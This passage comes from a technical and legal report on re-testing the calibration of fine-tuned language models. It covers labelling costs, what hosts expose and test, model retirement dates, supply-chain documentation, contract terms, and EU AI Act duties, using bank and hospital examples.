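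so the model is overconfident by ten points. The experts' sample has to be random, and the tester should make the correction separately for each range of confidence, since the judge's bias may differ between them.

Using the judge's grades modestly reduces the number of expert labels needed. If the squared correlation between the judge's grades and the experts' is 0.4, the 100 expert labels are as informative as about 156 would be alone. Arawjo considers the judge too poor to use if the squared correlation is below 0.2. His software does not report results with fewer than 15 human labels.

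### When to test again

The results of a re-test apply only to the configuration and group of users tested. Several kinds of change call for another re-test, and the old labels can be reused after only some of them.

| Change | What to run | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| New training, even a small top-up | Both test sets | Only for free text |
| A changed prompt, template or sampling setting | Both test sets | Only for free text |
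| A replaced underlying model | Both test sets | Only for free text |
| A quantised or merged copy | Both test sets | Only for free text |
| New users, languages or kinds of document | A new sample of their cases | Yes |

When a question has a fixed answer, the tester can reuse its label for each new model. Re-testing then takes little extra work, so it is reasonable to do it after every prompt change. But a team that keeps adjusting its system until it passes the same questions will gradually fit the system to those questions. The team should set aside some labelled cases and use them only before a release.

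Quantisation is easy to overlook because it can worsen calibration while the answers look much the same. The team also has to recheck any calibration correction after each change, since they fitted it to the old scores.

Re-testing is most expensive for new users, because nobody has labelled their questions yet. There is fairly encouraging evidence that a correction can carry over to new languages. When Zollo and colleagues fitted a correction on mathematics problems in some languages and tested it on others, average ECE was 0.081, compared with 0.135 for uncorrected token probabilities. But they also found that carrying a correction from one set of problems to another made calibration worse, so a customer can't assume that a correction will transfer.

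A model can also need a new test because the world has changed, even if the model and its users have not. Riley and colleagues point out that the covid-19 model did well in a test on 8,239 patients but needed a new test after vaccines arrived. A bank might need to re-test its model after a sharp change in interest rates. Labelling a small random sample of accepted answers every month would help the bank notice when it needs a new test.

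### The cost in labelled answers

The table gives a rough budget for the bank, assuming that 60% of answers score above the cut-off, as in the worked example.

| Purpose | Labelled answers |
|---|---|
| Intended use, enough for 400 above the cut-off | 670 |
| Outside the intended use | 200 |
| Three rare groups, 100 each | 300 |
| Total if the model passes | 1,170 |
| Fresh test after a correction | 670 |
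| Total if the model fails and the bank corrects its scores | 1,840 |

The failed test set can supply the labels for the correction, so only the fresh test needs new labels. At two minutes per label, the totals are about 39 and 61 hours of work. The bank may need less time because it already has verified figures for many past applications.

Re-testing calibration on free-text reports costs the hospital's supplier more. Experts have to grade both the original and the tuned model's answers, which roughly doubles the number of judgements, and a radiologist's time costs more than a clerk's. A judge model with a bias correction could reduce the number of expert labels needed by perhaps a third.

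A bank that can't run the full test could label just 400 randomly chosen answers from above the cut-off, which would take about 13 hours. This would probably reveal that one accepted answer in five is wrong, but it would not detect underconfidence or problems in rare groups.

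## What access, documents and contract terms each party has

A re-test requires the tuned model, its confidence scores, a sample of real cases and the correct answers to those cases. One organisation rarely has all four. The deployer usually has the cases and learns the outcomes, while the fine-tuner or the host controls the model and decides which scores others can see.

### Who can see what

The table describes a typical arrangement and lists the host and the base developer as separate companies. Where one company is both, as at OpenAI, it has everything in both columns. The hospital's route is "open weights" and the bank's is "service".

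| What | Route | Base developer | Host | Fine-tuner | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Open weights | Original only | No host | Original and tuned | Tuned, if it runs the model itself |
| | Service | Original only | Original and tuned | No | No |
| Token probabilities | Open weights | Original only | No host | Yes | Yes, if it runs the model itself |
| | Service | Original only | Yes | If the host returns them | If the host returns them and the fine-tuner passes them on |
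| Original training data | Either | Yes | No | Only what the developer publishes | Only what the developer publishes |
| Fine-tuning data | Open weights | No | No host | Yes | If the fine-tuner shares it |
| | Service | No | Yes, after the upload | Yes | If the fine-tuner shares it |
| Real inputs | Open weights | No | No host | If the deployer shares them | Yes |
| | Service | No | They pass through its servers | If they pass through its software | Yes |
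| Whether answers proved right | Either | No | No | If the deployer reports it | For the answers someone checks |

Outcomes are the hardest of these to get, and even a deployer learns only some of them. The bank's loan officers check only low-confidence answers, so the bank has to sample the high-confidence ones separately. At the hospital, a missed fracture may be found only at a follow-up scan, and the supplier learns of it only if the hospital reports it.

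A public test question may have been in the model's original training data, which makes the model's confidence on that question a poor guide to new ones. Only the base developer can check for this, but a fine-tuner can avoid the problem by testing on its own recent cases.

### Whether hosts return token probabilities

This kind of access can change quickly, as it has at Google. In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced that Google's cloud service would return the probability of each chosen token and of its top alternatives. A customer later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that the feature had worked on two preview versions of Gemini 3 and then stopped, with an error message that the model did not support it. A reply to J_Kvt's post on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*,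 describes the lack of support as intended for all 3.x models.

The forum reply is weaker evidence than formal documentation, but it fits what Schwager and colleagues found with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally available on 20 November 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. If the reply also holds for tuned versions, customers who tune that model can't measure the calibration of its token probabilities and would have to use another signal.

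Amazon offers more access on at least two of its routes. AWS's *API Reference* lists an option to return between 1 and 20 log-probabilities for Nova models on SageMaker, its machine-learning platform. Customers who import a custom model into Bedrock can also get log-probabilities, according to *Unlock model insights with log probability support for Amazon Bedrock*. The bank in the running example tunes its model inside Bedrock, so it needs to check whether it can get log-probabilities for that model. If not, it could tune an open-weight model elsewhere and import the result.

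Twenty probabilities are enough for many re-tests. For a yes-or-no or multiple-choice question, the tester needs only the probabilities of the possible answers. Temperature scaling works as well, because the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the raw scores:

$$\ln p_i - \ln p_j = z_i - z_j$$

Measures that use the whole vocabulary, such as token entropy, are out of reach.

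OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, does not mention token probabilities. A customer can check whether the tuned model returns them by sending it one request, and should do so before choosing a confidence signal for its software.

### What hosts test, and what they leave to customers

OpenAI and Microsoft test customers' fine-tuned models for harmful content, not calibration, before serving them. OpenAI assesses each model in 13 safety categories, such as harassment, instructions for self-harm and advice on illicit acts. Each category has a pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks a model that fails too many examples and tells the customer which categories caused the failure.

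Microsoft checks twice for violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate and unfairness, according to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. It first screens the training data, and after tuning it holds simulated conversations with the model. The service logs only whether the model is deployable, so a customer whose model passes doesn't learn by how much.

Neither company includes calibration in these tests, so a model could pass in every category and still be wrong on one in five of its most confident answers.

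The tests show that a host can examine every tuned model automatically. A calibration test would be harder to automate, because a host can try the same harmful prompts on every model but doesn't know the right answers to a bank's questions. The customer would have to supply labelled cases. Google already offers something similar. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes an optional evaluation that the customer configures and the service runs when tuning ends. This feature is still in preview and available in only one region.

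OpenAI leaves quality testing to the customer. It advises holding back part of the training data and using it to compare the tuned model with the original. It suggests starting with 50 examples. If a customer holds back ten of these and the model gets eight right, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from 49% to 94%, which is far too wide to judge a cut-off. OpenAI keeps copies of the model from the last three passes through the training data. Testing calibration on each copy is useful because confidence scores can change a lot from one pass to the next.

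Whether a model passes a host's test may also depend on when the customer requests it. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, an OpenAI customer reports that one fine-tuned model passed the safety tests, but a second, tuned with the same data, seed and settings, failed. The reply was that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence. Any host that tested calibration would need to publish its test version with each result.

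Customers shouldn't keep their only copy of a test set with a host either. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the closing date for its evaluation tool and directs customers to Promptfoo, a separate testing tool.

### What happens when a host retires the original model

A hosted fine-tuned model is available only as long as the host chooses to run it. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions together with the base model, while Microsoft keeps them running for another year, as the two companies' dates for GPT-4.1 show.

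| Host | New tuning ends | Original model retires | Tuned versions retire |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 January 2027 | 14 January 2027 | 14 January 2027 |
| Microsoft | 14 April 2027 at the earliest, for existing customers | 14 October 2026 | 14 October 2027 |

OpenAI customers can run a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 for eight days after they lose the ability to retrain it. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models, but it lists GPT-4.1's notice date as 14 October 2026, three months before the shutdown. Some customers may be able to keep a model longer by buying dedicated capacity.

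OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement and advises customers to run representative requests on both models and compare outputs, latency and cost. A customer with a confidence cut-off should also compare calibration, while both models are still available.

Microsoft's extended support includes a year in which customers can use their tuned model but not the original, so they can't re-test the two side by side. They can compare them only if they saved the original's answers and confidence scores beforehand. Microsoft employee davevoutila (2026) writes in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that hundreds of customers use tuned versions of those two models.

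On Amazon Bedrock, a model enters a "Legacy" period before it reaches its end of life. Customers who tuned the model before the Legacy period can keep their existing deployments and create new ones. After end of life, requests to the original model fail unless the customer has a private arrangement with the provider. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* applies these rules only to models launched on Bedrock before 7 September 2026, including the bank's Llama 3.1 8B, and later models have their own rules.

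Google Cloud blocks new tuning a month before a model retires and then makes the model inaccessible. Its general description of retirement does not mention tuned versions, but according to an email from Google that a customer quotes in the forum post *Vertex*, Gemini 1.0 Pro ended in April 2025, "including all fine-tuned versions".

Microsoft scheduled Llama 3.1 8B for retirement from its catalogue on 13 June 2026, but the hospital's supplier has its own copy of the weights, so it can run both the original and the tuned version for as long as it likes.

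### What open-weight developers ask of fine-tuners

A supplier that downloads weights has no host to test its model or block it. The base developer provides a licence and some documentation, usually including a model card, which describes the model's training, intended uses and limits. Some developers ask for tests in these documents, but in general terms. Google, for example, tells fine-tuners to validate adapted versions of MedGemma but lets them decide whether validation includes calibration, and on how many cases.

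Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) divides responsibilities more fully. The Partnership, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society, later expanded the guidance to cover organisations that adapt, host or build on open models. The guidance makes the original developer mainly responsible for evaluating safety and misuse, with adapters and application developers supporting. Adapters and application developers lead on measures specific to one use, including continuing evaluations to keep the adapted model's outputs safe and unbiased. A calibration test on radiology reports fits among these measures because it depends on the use.

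The guidance is voluntary, and Partnership on AI acknowledges that developers have little control over whether anyone follows their advice once a model is in circulation. It suggests that the websites where people share models could check whether a model's documentation covers training data, performance, known limitations and appropriate testing. A calibration record could be part of that check.

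It also raises two objections to requiring such a review before upload. Developers who constantly update their models would have to wait for each review, and the website might start to look like a publisher instead of a neutral platform. A third problem is that many commercial models never pass through such a site, including the one the hospital's supplier delivers directly.

### What gets lost along a chain of models

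A model's documentation can get lost as one company builds on another's work, even if the model was well documented at first. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) represents these supply chains as graphs, with arrows from each model or dataset to whatever it contributes to. A developer usually knows the components it uses directly but may know little about those further up the chain.

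Hopkins and colleagues give a hypothetical example about confidence. If some records are in both the base model's training data and the data a company later uses for fine-tuning, the tuned model may be overconfident on those records. The company has no reason to look for the problem because it doesn't know about the overlap. The researchers did not test calibration; their experiments concern explanations and fairness.

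The first set concerns explanations of individual decisions, such as why a hiring tool rejected an applicant. An employer may combine several companies' models to process CVs and predict performance. It can probe its own model to see how each input affects the result, but it relies on the upstream developers to explain theirs. It then multiplies its own results by theirs, using the chain rule from calculus. Hopkins and colleagues compare this combined explanation with one computed with access to the whole system.

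For a chain of $d$ models, they prove that the expected squared error of the final explanation, $e_1$, is limited by the error at the top of the chain, $e_d$:

$$e_1 \le C_3^{\,d-1}\,e_d + C_4 \sum_{\tau=1}^{d-1} C_3^{\,\tau-1}$$

The constants $C_3$ and $C_4$ depend on how strongly each model responds to its inputs and how noisy each explanation is. If $C_3$ is 2, the error after a chain of four models can be as large as eight times the original error plus $7C_4$. This upper limit grows exponentially with the length of the chain only if $C_3$ is above 1, and the typical error may be smaller.

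The researchers found the same tendency in simulations, where they trained small neural networks on artificial data with 12 input features and arranged them in chains of different lengths and widths. The combined explanations diverged further from the full-access ones as the chains grew longer and as each model drew on more models upstream. Applicants who followed a combined explanation would have had to change more about themselves to reverse a decision.

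Confidence scores can go wrong in a similar way when one model feeds another. Suppose the bank uses one model to read scanned pages and a second to extract the applicant's income. The first reads 95% of pages correctly, and the second is right 95% of the time when the text is correct. A developer that tested the second model on clean text would accurately report 95%, but if a misread page always produces a wrong figure, the combined system is right only about 90% of the time.

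The second set of experiments tested whether a property that a developer builds into a base model survives fine-tuning. The researchers used image classifiers that identify land birds and water birds, and treated the photo background as the sensitive attribute. They trained base models with fairness penalties of different strengths, then fine-tuned them with separate fairness penalties, producing more than 10,000 models in all.

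A proof for a simplified version of this setting shows that a tuned model doesn't necessarily inherit the base model's fairness, because fine-tuning can undo it. In the experiments, stronger fairness penalties applied by the base developer left the tuned models with a worse trade-off between accuracy and fairness. A fine-tuner could therefore lose the benefit of the base developer's choice and still be left with the worse trade-off.

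These were small classifiers, and the researchers tuned only the final layer. The study supports the general point that a claim about a base model does not automatically apply to models derived from it. The before-and-after measurements of tuned language models described earlier are much stronger evidence about calibration.

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer or deployer places ahead of the user's request, and several organisations may each add their own. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position is Power* that each contributor often sees only its own part, so perhaps nobody knows the full text. They tested six commercial models with descriptions of 50 demographic groups. All six gave more biased descriptions of people when the demographic information was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

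Neumann and colleagues measured bias, but Kim and Kang found that prompts also change measured confidence. If a host or base developer edits a hidden instruction, the calibration of the bank's model could change even if the bank has changed nothing itself.

### What a re-testable claim has to record

A useful calibration claim contains enough detail for another organisation to repeat the test and tell whether the result has changed. A statement such as "the model is well calibrated" is too vague for this. The table uses invented figures to show what the hospital's supplier might record.

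| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, supplier's tuning run 7, 4-bit copy, checksum of the weights file |
| Confidence signal | Token probability of "yes" or "no" after the fracture question |
| Prompt and settings | Full text of all instructions, chat template, no random sampling |
| Data | 670 randomly chosen reports from two hospitals, all later than the tuning data, labelled by two radiologists |
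| Metric | Share of answers above 0.85 that are right; ECE with ten equal-sized bins; Brier score |
| Sample size | 670 answers, of which 400 are above 0.85 |
| Main result | 360 of the 400 right (90%), with a 95% interval of 87% to 93% |
| Changes that void the claim | New training, prompt, template or number of bits; a new scanner or patient group |

A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and a different file will almost certainly produce a different code. The hospital can use a checksum to confirm that it received the copy the supplier tested. The bank never holds the weights, so it can't do this and has to record the host's name for the tuned model, the tuning job and the dated version of the base model.

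The date matters because the model version behind some names changes. Google Cloud, for example, offers aliases that always point to the latest stable version of a model, so a claim that gives only the alias could refer to one version in March and another in June.

The settings need to include whether the model reasons before answering. For models that support reasoning, Google Cloud suggests turning it off or to its lowest level after supervised fine-tuning, because the tuned model learns to answer without it. If a customer follows this advice but compares the tuned model with an original that still reasons, any difference in calibration may partly or wholly come from the reasoning setting. Nakkiran and colleagues found that reasoning before answering can affect calibration on its own.

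Hidden instructions are harder to record, but the bank can at least run the same few dozen questions every week and check whether the answers and scores change. It doesn't need labels for this comparison. Small variations are normal on hosted models, but a clear shift would suggest that something upstream has changed and that the old claim may no longer hold.

The supplier should also keep a file that records each answer's confidence, correctness and group. Anyone with the file can compute a different metric or use different bins without repeating the test. The file can leave out the text of the reports, so it is easier for the supplier to share than the medical records.

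A calibration claim about a hosted model should expire no later than the day the host retires the model or stops returning the confidence signal. Base developers rarely publish calibration figures, so the fine-tuner's record will usually be the first calibration record for the model.

### The contract terms lawyers propose

Contracts could oblige companies to exchange this information. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, gives one possible list of such obligations for developers who license general-purpose models to others. The firm is concerned that a developer may remain responsible under EU law for documenting a model that a customer has changed, but have no legal right to learn what the customer did.

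Orrick suggests that the developer require its licensees to:

- report modifications and fine-tuning promptly
- allow audits
- provide the documentation the developer needs under EU law
- pay the cost of updating the developer's regulatory disclosures
- compensate the developer for fines caused by the licensee's breach
- keep to agreed limits on how they modify the model.

It also suggests stating in the licence that a company releasing a modified model under its own name becomes that model's provider.

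Under these terms, information and money go up the chain to the base developer. The hospital and the bank act on confidence scores at the other end of the chain, so they would want similar terms for calibration that run down to them.

The most valuable contract term would be notice of changes. The fine-tuner would warn the deployer before delivering a retrained or compressed model, and the host would warn it before changing the underlying model version, a hidden instruction or the available confidence signals. The deployer needs enough notice to re-test, and a few days would be tight for the bank, whose full test takes about 39 hours of labelling.

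The deployer's audit right can be limited to submitting cases, getting back the scores its software will use, and seeing the fine-tuner's file of results. The deployer doesn't need the weights. An audit by the base developer would be harder because it would require patient records or loan files that the deployer may not be free to share. The deployer could instead run the test itself and send the base developer only the scores and labels.

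The documentation clause could require a completed record like the one above. Otherwise, a supplier can satisfy a general duty to "provide documentation" with a model card that has no calibration figures.

The indemnity Orrick proposes covers regulatory fines, not the losses a bank suffers from acting on wrong answers. A bank could ask its supplier to promise that at least 85% of accepted answers will be right, but they might disagree about whether the supplier kept the promise. If 332 of 400 sampled answers were right, the result would be 83%, with an interval of 79% to 86%. The bank could argue that 83% falls short, and the supplier could reply that the interval includes 85%. For the promise to mean much, the contract has to fix in advance the sample size and the rule for deciding whether the supplier kept it.

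Most customers of a large host will also find it hard to negotiate any of this. Google Cloud's agreements exclude supervised fine-tuning even from their service-level objectives, and guaranteeing calibration would be a much bigger commitment.

### Why these terms fit open-source licences badly

A developer can publish a model's weights under a restrictive licence, so an open-weight model is not necessarily open source. Orrick explains that the EU AI Act exempts open-source models from some obligations, but only if users can freely access, use, modify and redistribute them. A developer that demands reports, audits or payment from everyone who fine-tunes its model risks losing the exemption.

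The European Commission allows a licence to include specific, safety-oriented terms that reasonably restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A ban on using a tuned version for diagnosis until someone has re-tested its calibration might qualify, but a general right to audit every fine-tuner looks harder to defend. Orrick warns that nobody has defined which terms meet the condition, so a developer that adds one takes a legal risk to protect people it will never deal with.

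Even lawful terms can be hard to enforce. Partnership on AI notes that usually only the rights holder or its agent can enforce a licence, and that people can easily share open models outside the developer's control. Meta would have to find the hospital's supplier before it could ask for a calibration test. A company that merges two models may face conflicting licences. Strict terms could also drive users towards models with more permissive licences, which may be less safe.

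Whatever licence covers Meta's weights, the hospital can make payment in its contract with the supplier depend on a completed calibration record, a test on the hospital's own reports and advance notice of each new version.

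## What EU law requires

EU law does not expressly require anyone to re-test a model's calibration after fine-tuning. The nearest duty is in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, which will require companies that supply "high-risk" systems to test them, declare how accurate they are and monitor them in use. This duty starts in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Whether it covers calibration depends on what "accuracy" means. From 9 December 2026, a revised product liability law can also make a fine-tuner liable for injuries that its modified product causes.

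The AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. A general-purpose AI model, such as Llama 3.1 8B, can perform a wide range of tasks. A system is what people use, such as the hospital's fracture tool, which combines a tuned model with prompts, software and a cut-off.

Most duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops a model or system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. Meta is the provider of Llama 3.1 8B, and the hospital's supplier is the provider of the fracture tool. A company that builds a system for its own use can also be its provider, so the bank may be both provider and deployer.

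### When a fine-tuner becomes a model provider

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out when fine-tuning turns a customer into a model provider, which the AI Act doesn't specify. A customer who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm across the EU). The main indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

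Ordinary fine-tuning comes nowhere near this. A common approximation is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens needs about $6ND$ operations. For an illustrative model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, that is

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 7.2 \times 10^{23}$$

A third of this is $2.4 \times 10^{23}$. Now suppose a customer tunes the model on 2,000 examples of 500 tokens each and makes three passes through them. That is 3 million tokens, which takes

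$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (3 \times 10^{6}) \approx 1.4 \times 10^{17}$$

operations, about 1.7 million times below the threshold. The number of parameters appears in both calculations and cancels out, so a customer who tunes all the weights reaches the threshold only by training on a third as many tokens as the original developer did. Here that would be 5 trillion.

If a fine-tuner can neither find out nor estimate how much computation the original training took, the European Commission (2025) replaces the threshold with a fixed one of $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations if the original model carries systemic risk, or $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ if it doesn't. The lower figure is about a seventh of the real threshold for the illustrative model, but the customer's tuning still uses about 230,000 times less computation than the lower figure.

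The one-third test is only an indicator, and Orrick notes that other facts could also show a significant change. But in its answers to common questions, the European Commission says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and the only example it gives is using more than a third of the original compute. These documents aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

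Orrick also notes that the guidelines don't address modifications that add up over time. This matters little to ordinary customers, because a customer that repeated the tuning described above once a day would need more than 4,500 years to reach the threshold.

This test measures the compute used for fine-tuning, which is a poor guide to how much calibration changes. In the Luxembourgish study described earlier, a single pass through 57,185 cases removed almost all of one model's calibration error. At 500 tokens per case, that would take about $1.4 \times 10^{18}$ operations for a model with 8 billion parameters, far below the level at which the Commission expects a significant change.

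### Who updates the documentation below the threshold

Model providers must document their models, including how they tested them and the results, and keep the documentation up to date. They must also tell companies that build on a model about its capabilities and limitations. If Meta published a calibration figure for Llama, it could appear in these documents. The figure may be wrong after the hospital's supplier fine-tunes the model, but no rule clearly requires anyone to correct it, because Meta's documents describe its original model and the supplier isn't a model provider.

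Responsibility is less clear when a customer fine-tunes a model through a hosted service. The European Commission treats all further development by or for the original provider as part of the same model's lifecycle, and the provider must keep the documentation up to date throughout that lifecycle. The Commission also says that who counts as having modified a model may depend on who controls the weights, and gives fine-tuning through an online service as an example. If OpenAI fine-tunes its own model on a customer's data and keeps the weights, one could argue that OpenAI made the modification and must update its documentation.

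That argument doesn't help the bank, which tunes Meta's model on Amazon's servers. Amazon controls the tuned weights but isn't the original provider, so at most it would be another modifier far below the threshold.

Crossing the threshold wouldn't fully solve the problem either, because the new provider's duties cover only the modification. It has to document what it changed and what data it used, and apply the copyright rules to that data. The Commission doesn't ask it to repeat the original developer's evaluations. If the original model carries systemic risk, the new provider must also assess and reduce that risk, but this duty concerns large-scale harm rather than whether a bank can trust a score of 0.9.

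The Act exempts open-source models from these documentation duties unless they carry systemic risk. Llama 3.1 doesn't seem to qualify, because Meta's licence requires extra permission above a certain number of users and the Commission excludes such licences. Meta therefore probably has to meet these duties, although the deadline is August 2027 for models that were on the EU market before August 2025.

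### Which systems are high-risk, and from when

The rules for systems don't depend on how much computation anyone used. A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may have a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as assessing people's creditworthiness or screening job applicants. Or it may be a product, or a safety component of one, that needs outside assessment under existing EU safety law. Software that helps diagnose fractures usually falls into the second group, as a medical device.

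It is less clear whether the bank's system is high-risk. A model that scored mortgage applicants would be on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but the bank's model only extracts figures from their documents. The Act lets a provider classify a system as not high-risk if it does only preparatory work for a listed purpose and poses no significant risk. The bank would have to document its reasons, and the authorities could reasonably disagree, because a wrong income figure can decide whether someone gets a mortgage. The Commission published draft guidelines on such classifications on 19 May 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

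The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of them. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026 in the Official Journal. Other dates in circulation may refer to Parliament's adoption of its position (16 June), the Council's decision (29 June), publication in the Journal (24 July), or entry into force (27 July).

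| Date | What begins or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's power to fine those providers |
| 9 December 2026 | Revised product liability rules |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed purposes, such as credit scoring and recruitment |
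| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

A system already on the market when the Act's rules for it begin to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. If the supplier starts selling its fracture tool in 2027, it can keep selling the same design after August 2028 without meeting the new requirements, unless the tool is intended for public authorities. The Act doesn't specify whether another round of fine-tuning counts as a significant design change. A supplier that wants to stay exempt therefore has a reason to stop improving its model, or to describe each new version as a minor update.

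### What providers of high-risk systems must declare

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must declare the level of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, those instructions must also describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy, give deployers enough information to interpret the output properly and, where appropriate, describe how the system performs for particular groups of people. The 2026 amendments left both articles unchanged.

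These duties apply to the finished system, so the supplier has to test the tuned model as part of the fracture tool rather than copy accuracy figures from Meta's model card. The law therefore requires the provider of a high-risk system to measure its performance after fine-tuning.

A provider can comply with a literal reading of this duty and still miss a serious calibration problem. Suppose a model's answers skip review when its confidence is above a cut-off. Of every 100 answers, 60 are above the cut-off, and 54 of those are right, as are 18 of the other 40. After another round of tuning, 48 of the 60 and 24 of the 40 are right. Accuracy is still 72%, but the number of wrong answers that skip review has doubled from 6 to 12.

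### Does "accuracy" include calibration?

The requirements for high-risk systems list accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but not calibration. If accuracy has its usual technical meaning, a provider can declare it without disclosing anything about calibration. In the six-model comparison described earlier, a provider that declared only accuracy would have reported an improvement after tuning, even though calibration became much worse.

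There are also good arguments for a broader reading. Article 15 refers to "relevant accuracy metrics" in the plural, which suggests that the right measure depends on how people use the system. If a hospital sends only low-confidence reports to a radiologist, accuracy on the high-confidence reports is relevant. Article 13 supports this reading, because a doctor can't interpret "95% confidence" without knowing how often such answers are right. Article 14, on human oversight, also requires providers to help the people supervising a system interpret its output correctly and avoid relying on it too much.

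In its 2023 request for technical standards under the Act, the Commission told the European standards bodies to understand accuracy as a system's ability to perform the task it was designed for, and not to confuse this with the narrower statistical measure. Calibration fits that definition if the task includes deciding which answers need review, but it fits less well if the system shows no confidence score and nobody acts on one.

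The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting standards for the high-risk requirements. A provider that follows a finished standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers, but only once the EU has published a reference to the standard in the Official Journal. The EU gave the late arrival of standards as one of its reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. A final standard that named calibration measures would largely settle which ones providers should use. Without one, each provider has to choose its own metrics and be ready to defend the choice.

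A cautious provider can avoid most of the uncertainty by declaring what share of the answers above the cut-off are correct. This is an accuracy figure on any reading, because it measures accuracy on a subset of answers, and it is the figure that matters most to a deployer with a cut-off. Whether ECE is an "accuracy metric" is more open to dispute, but a provider can declare it too.

### When a change requires a new assessment

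Before supplying a high-risk system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Depending on the system, the provider may do this itself or need an outside body. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change, made after the system is on the market or in use, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose the system was assessed for.

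*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, applies this definition to a recruitment case. In the example, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. Its human resources department then uses the system to assess existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance data, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. CERRE concludes that this is probably a substantial modification, because the original assessment covered neither the new purpose nor the new data. CERRE's members include regulators and companies, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among those that supported or contributed to the series that includes the paper.

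The paper then describes four smaller changes and leaves their status open:

- The retailer uses the system for all its vacancies instead of only entry-level ones.
- It retrains the system on the latest twelve months of applications.
- It adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off, using settings the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version.

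For the reasons given earlier, calibration should be re-tested when the model is replaced or retrained, when the scoring weights change, or when new kinds of people apply. Lowering the cut-off does not change calibration, but it lets through candidates with less certain scores. There are therefore technical reasons to re-test after many more changes than the legal definition clearly covers.

Whether worse calibration makes a change "substantial" may depend on what the provider declared. Suppose the fracture tool's instructions state that 90% of answers above the cut-off are right, and an unplanned round of tuning lowers that to 80%. The declaration is now false, so there is a strong argument that the change has affected compliance. If the instructions give only overall accuracy, and that hasn't changed, the argument is much weaker. Providers that tell customers more about calibration therefore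 face more reassessment, which gives them a reason to disclose less.

Providers can reduce this burden by planning changes in advance, because a change foreseen in the first assessment isn't a substantial modification. Under Article 43(4), the same applies to systems that keep learning in use, provided the technical documentation describes the planned changes. The supplier could plan to retune its model every quarter on reports of the same kind, and to release a new version only if it passes a calibration test with a fixed sample size and tolerance. A plan that promised only "periodic retraining" would not protect anyone. CERRE observes that the breadth of the first assessment is a strategic choice, because it determines who carries the burden of reassessment later.

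When a new assessment is necessary, the provider may not have to repeat every test. CERRE cites the Blue Guide, the Commission's general handbook on EU product rules, under which a manufacturer needn't redo tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. This exception probably doesn't excuse a fine-tuner from re-testing confidence scores, because often only a new measurement can show that tuning didn't affect them.

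CERRE wants the Commission to keep routine updates outside the definition, so that providers aren't discouraged from improving their systems. It also suggests checking periodically whether a series of small changes has become substantial in total. A calibration test against the figures from the first assessment would suit this check, because several small tuning runs could each stay within tolerance but together move the model far from its original calibration.

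The Commission has promised guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the AI value chain (the companies that contribute to a system). Neither had been published when CERRE wrote in June 2026, and no draft appears to have come out since. The July amendments added deployers' duties to the subjects the guidelines must cover but set no deadline for that part.

### An update that affects other systems

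Most of these rules apply to one system at a time. CERRE illustrates the weakness of this approach with a hospital that uses four systems from different vendors. System A estimates a patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses, and System C uses it to set the sensitivity of its alarms after the operation. System D allocates beds based partly on C's output.

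The vendor of System A then recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had planned this kind of update, so it probably isn't a substantial modification. But the developers of B and C tested their systems with A's old scores, and C may now perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

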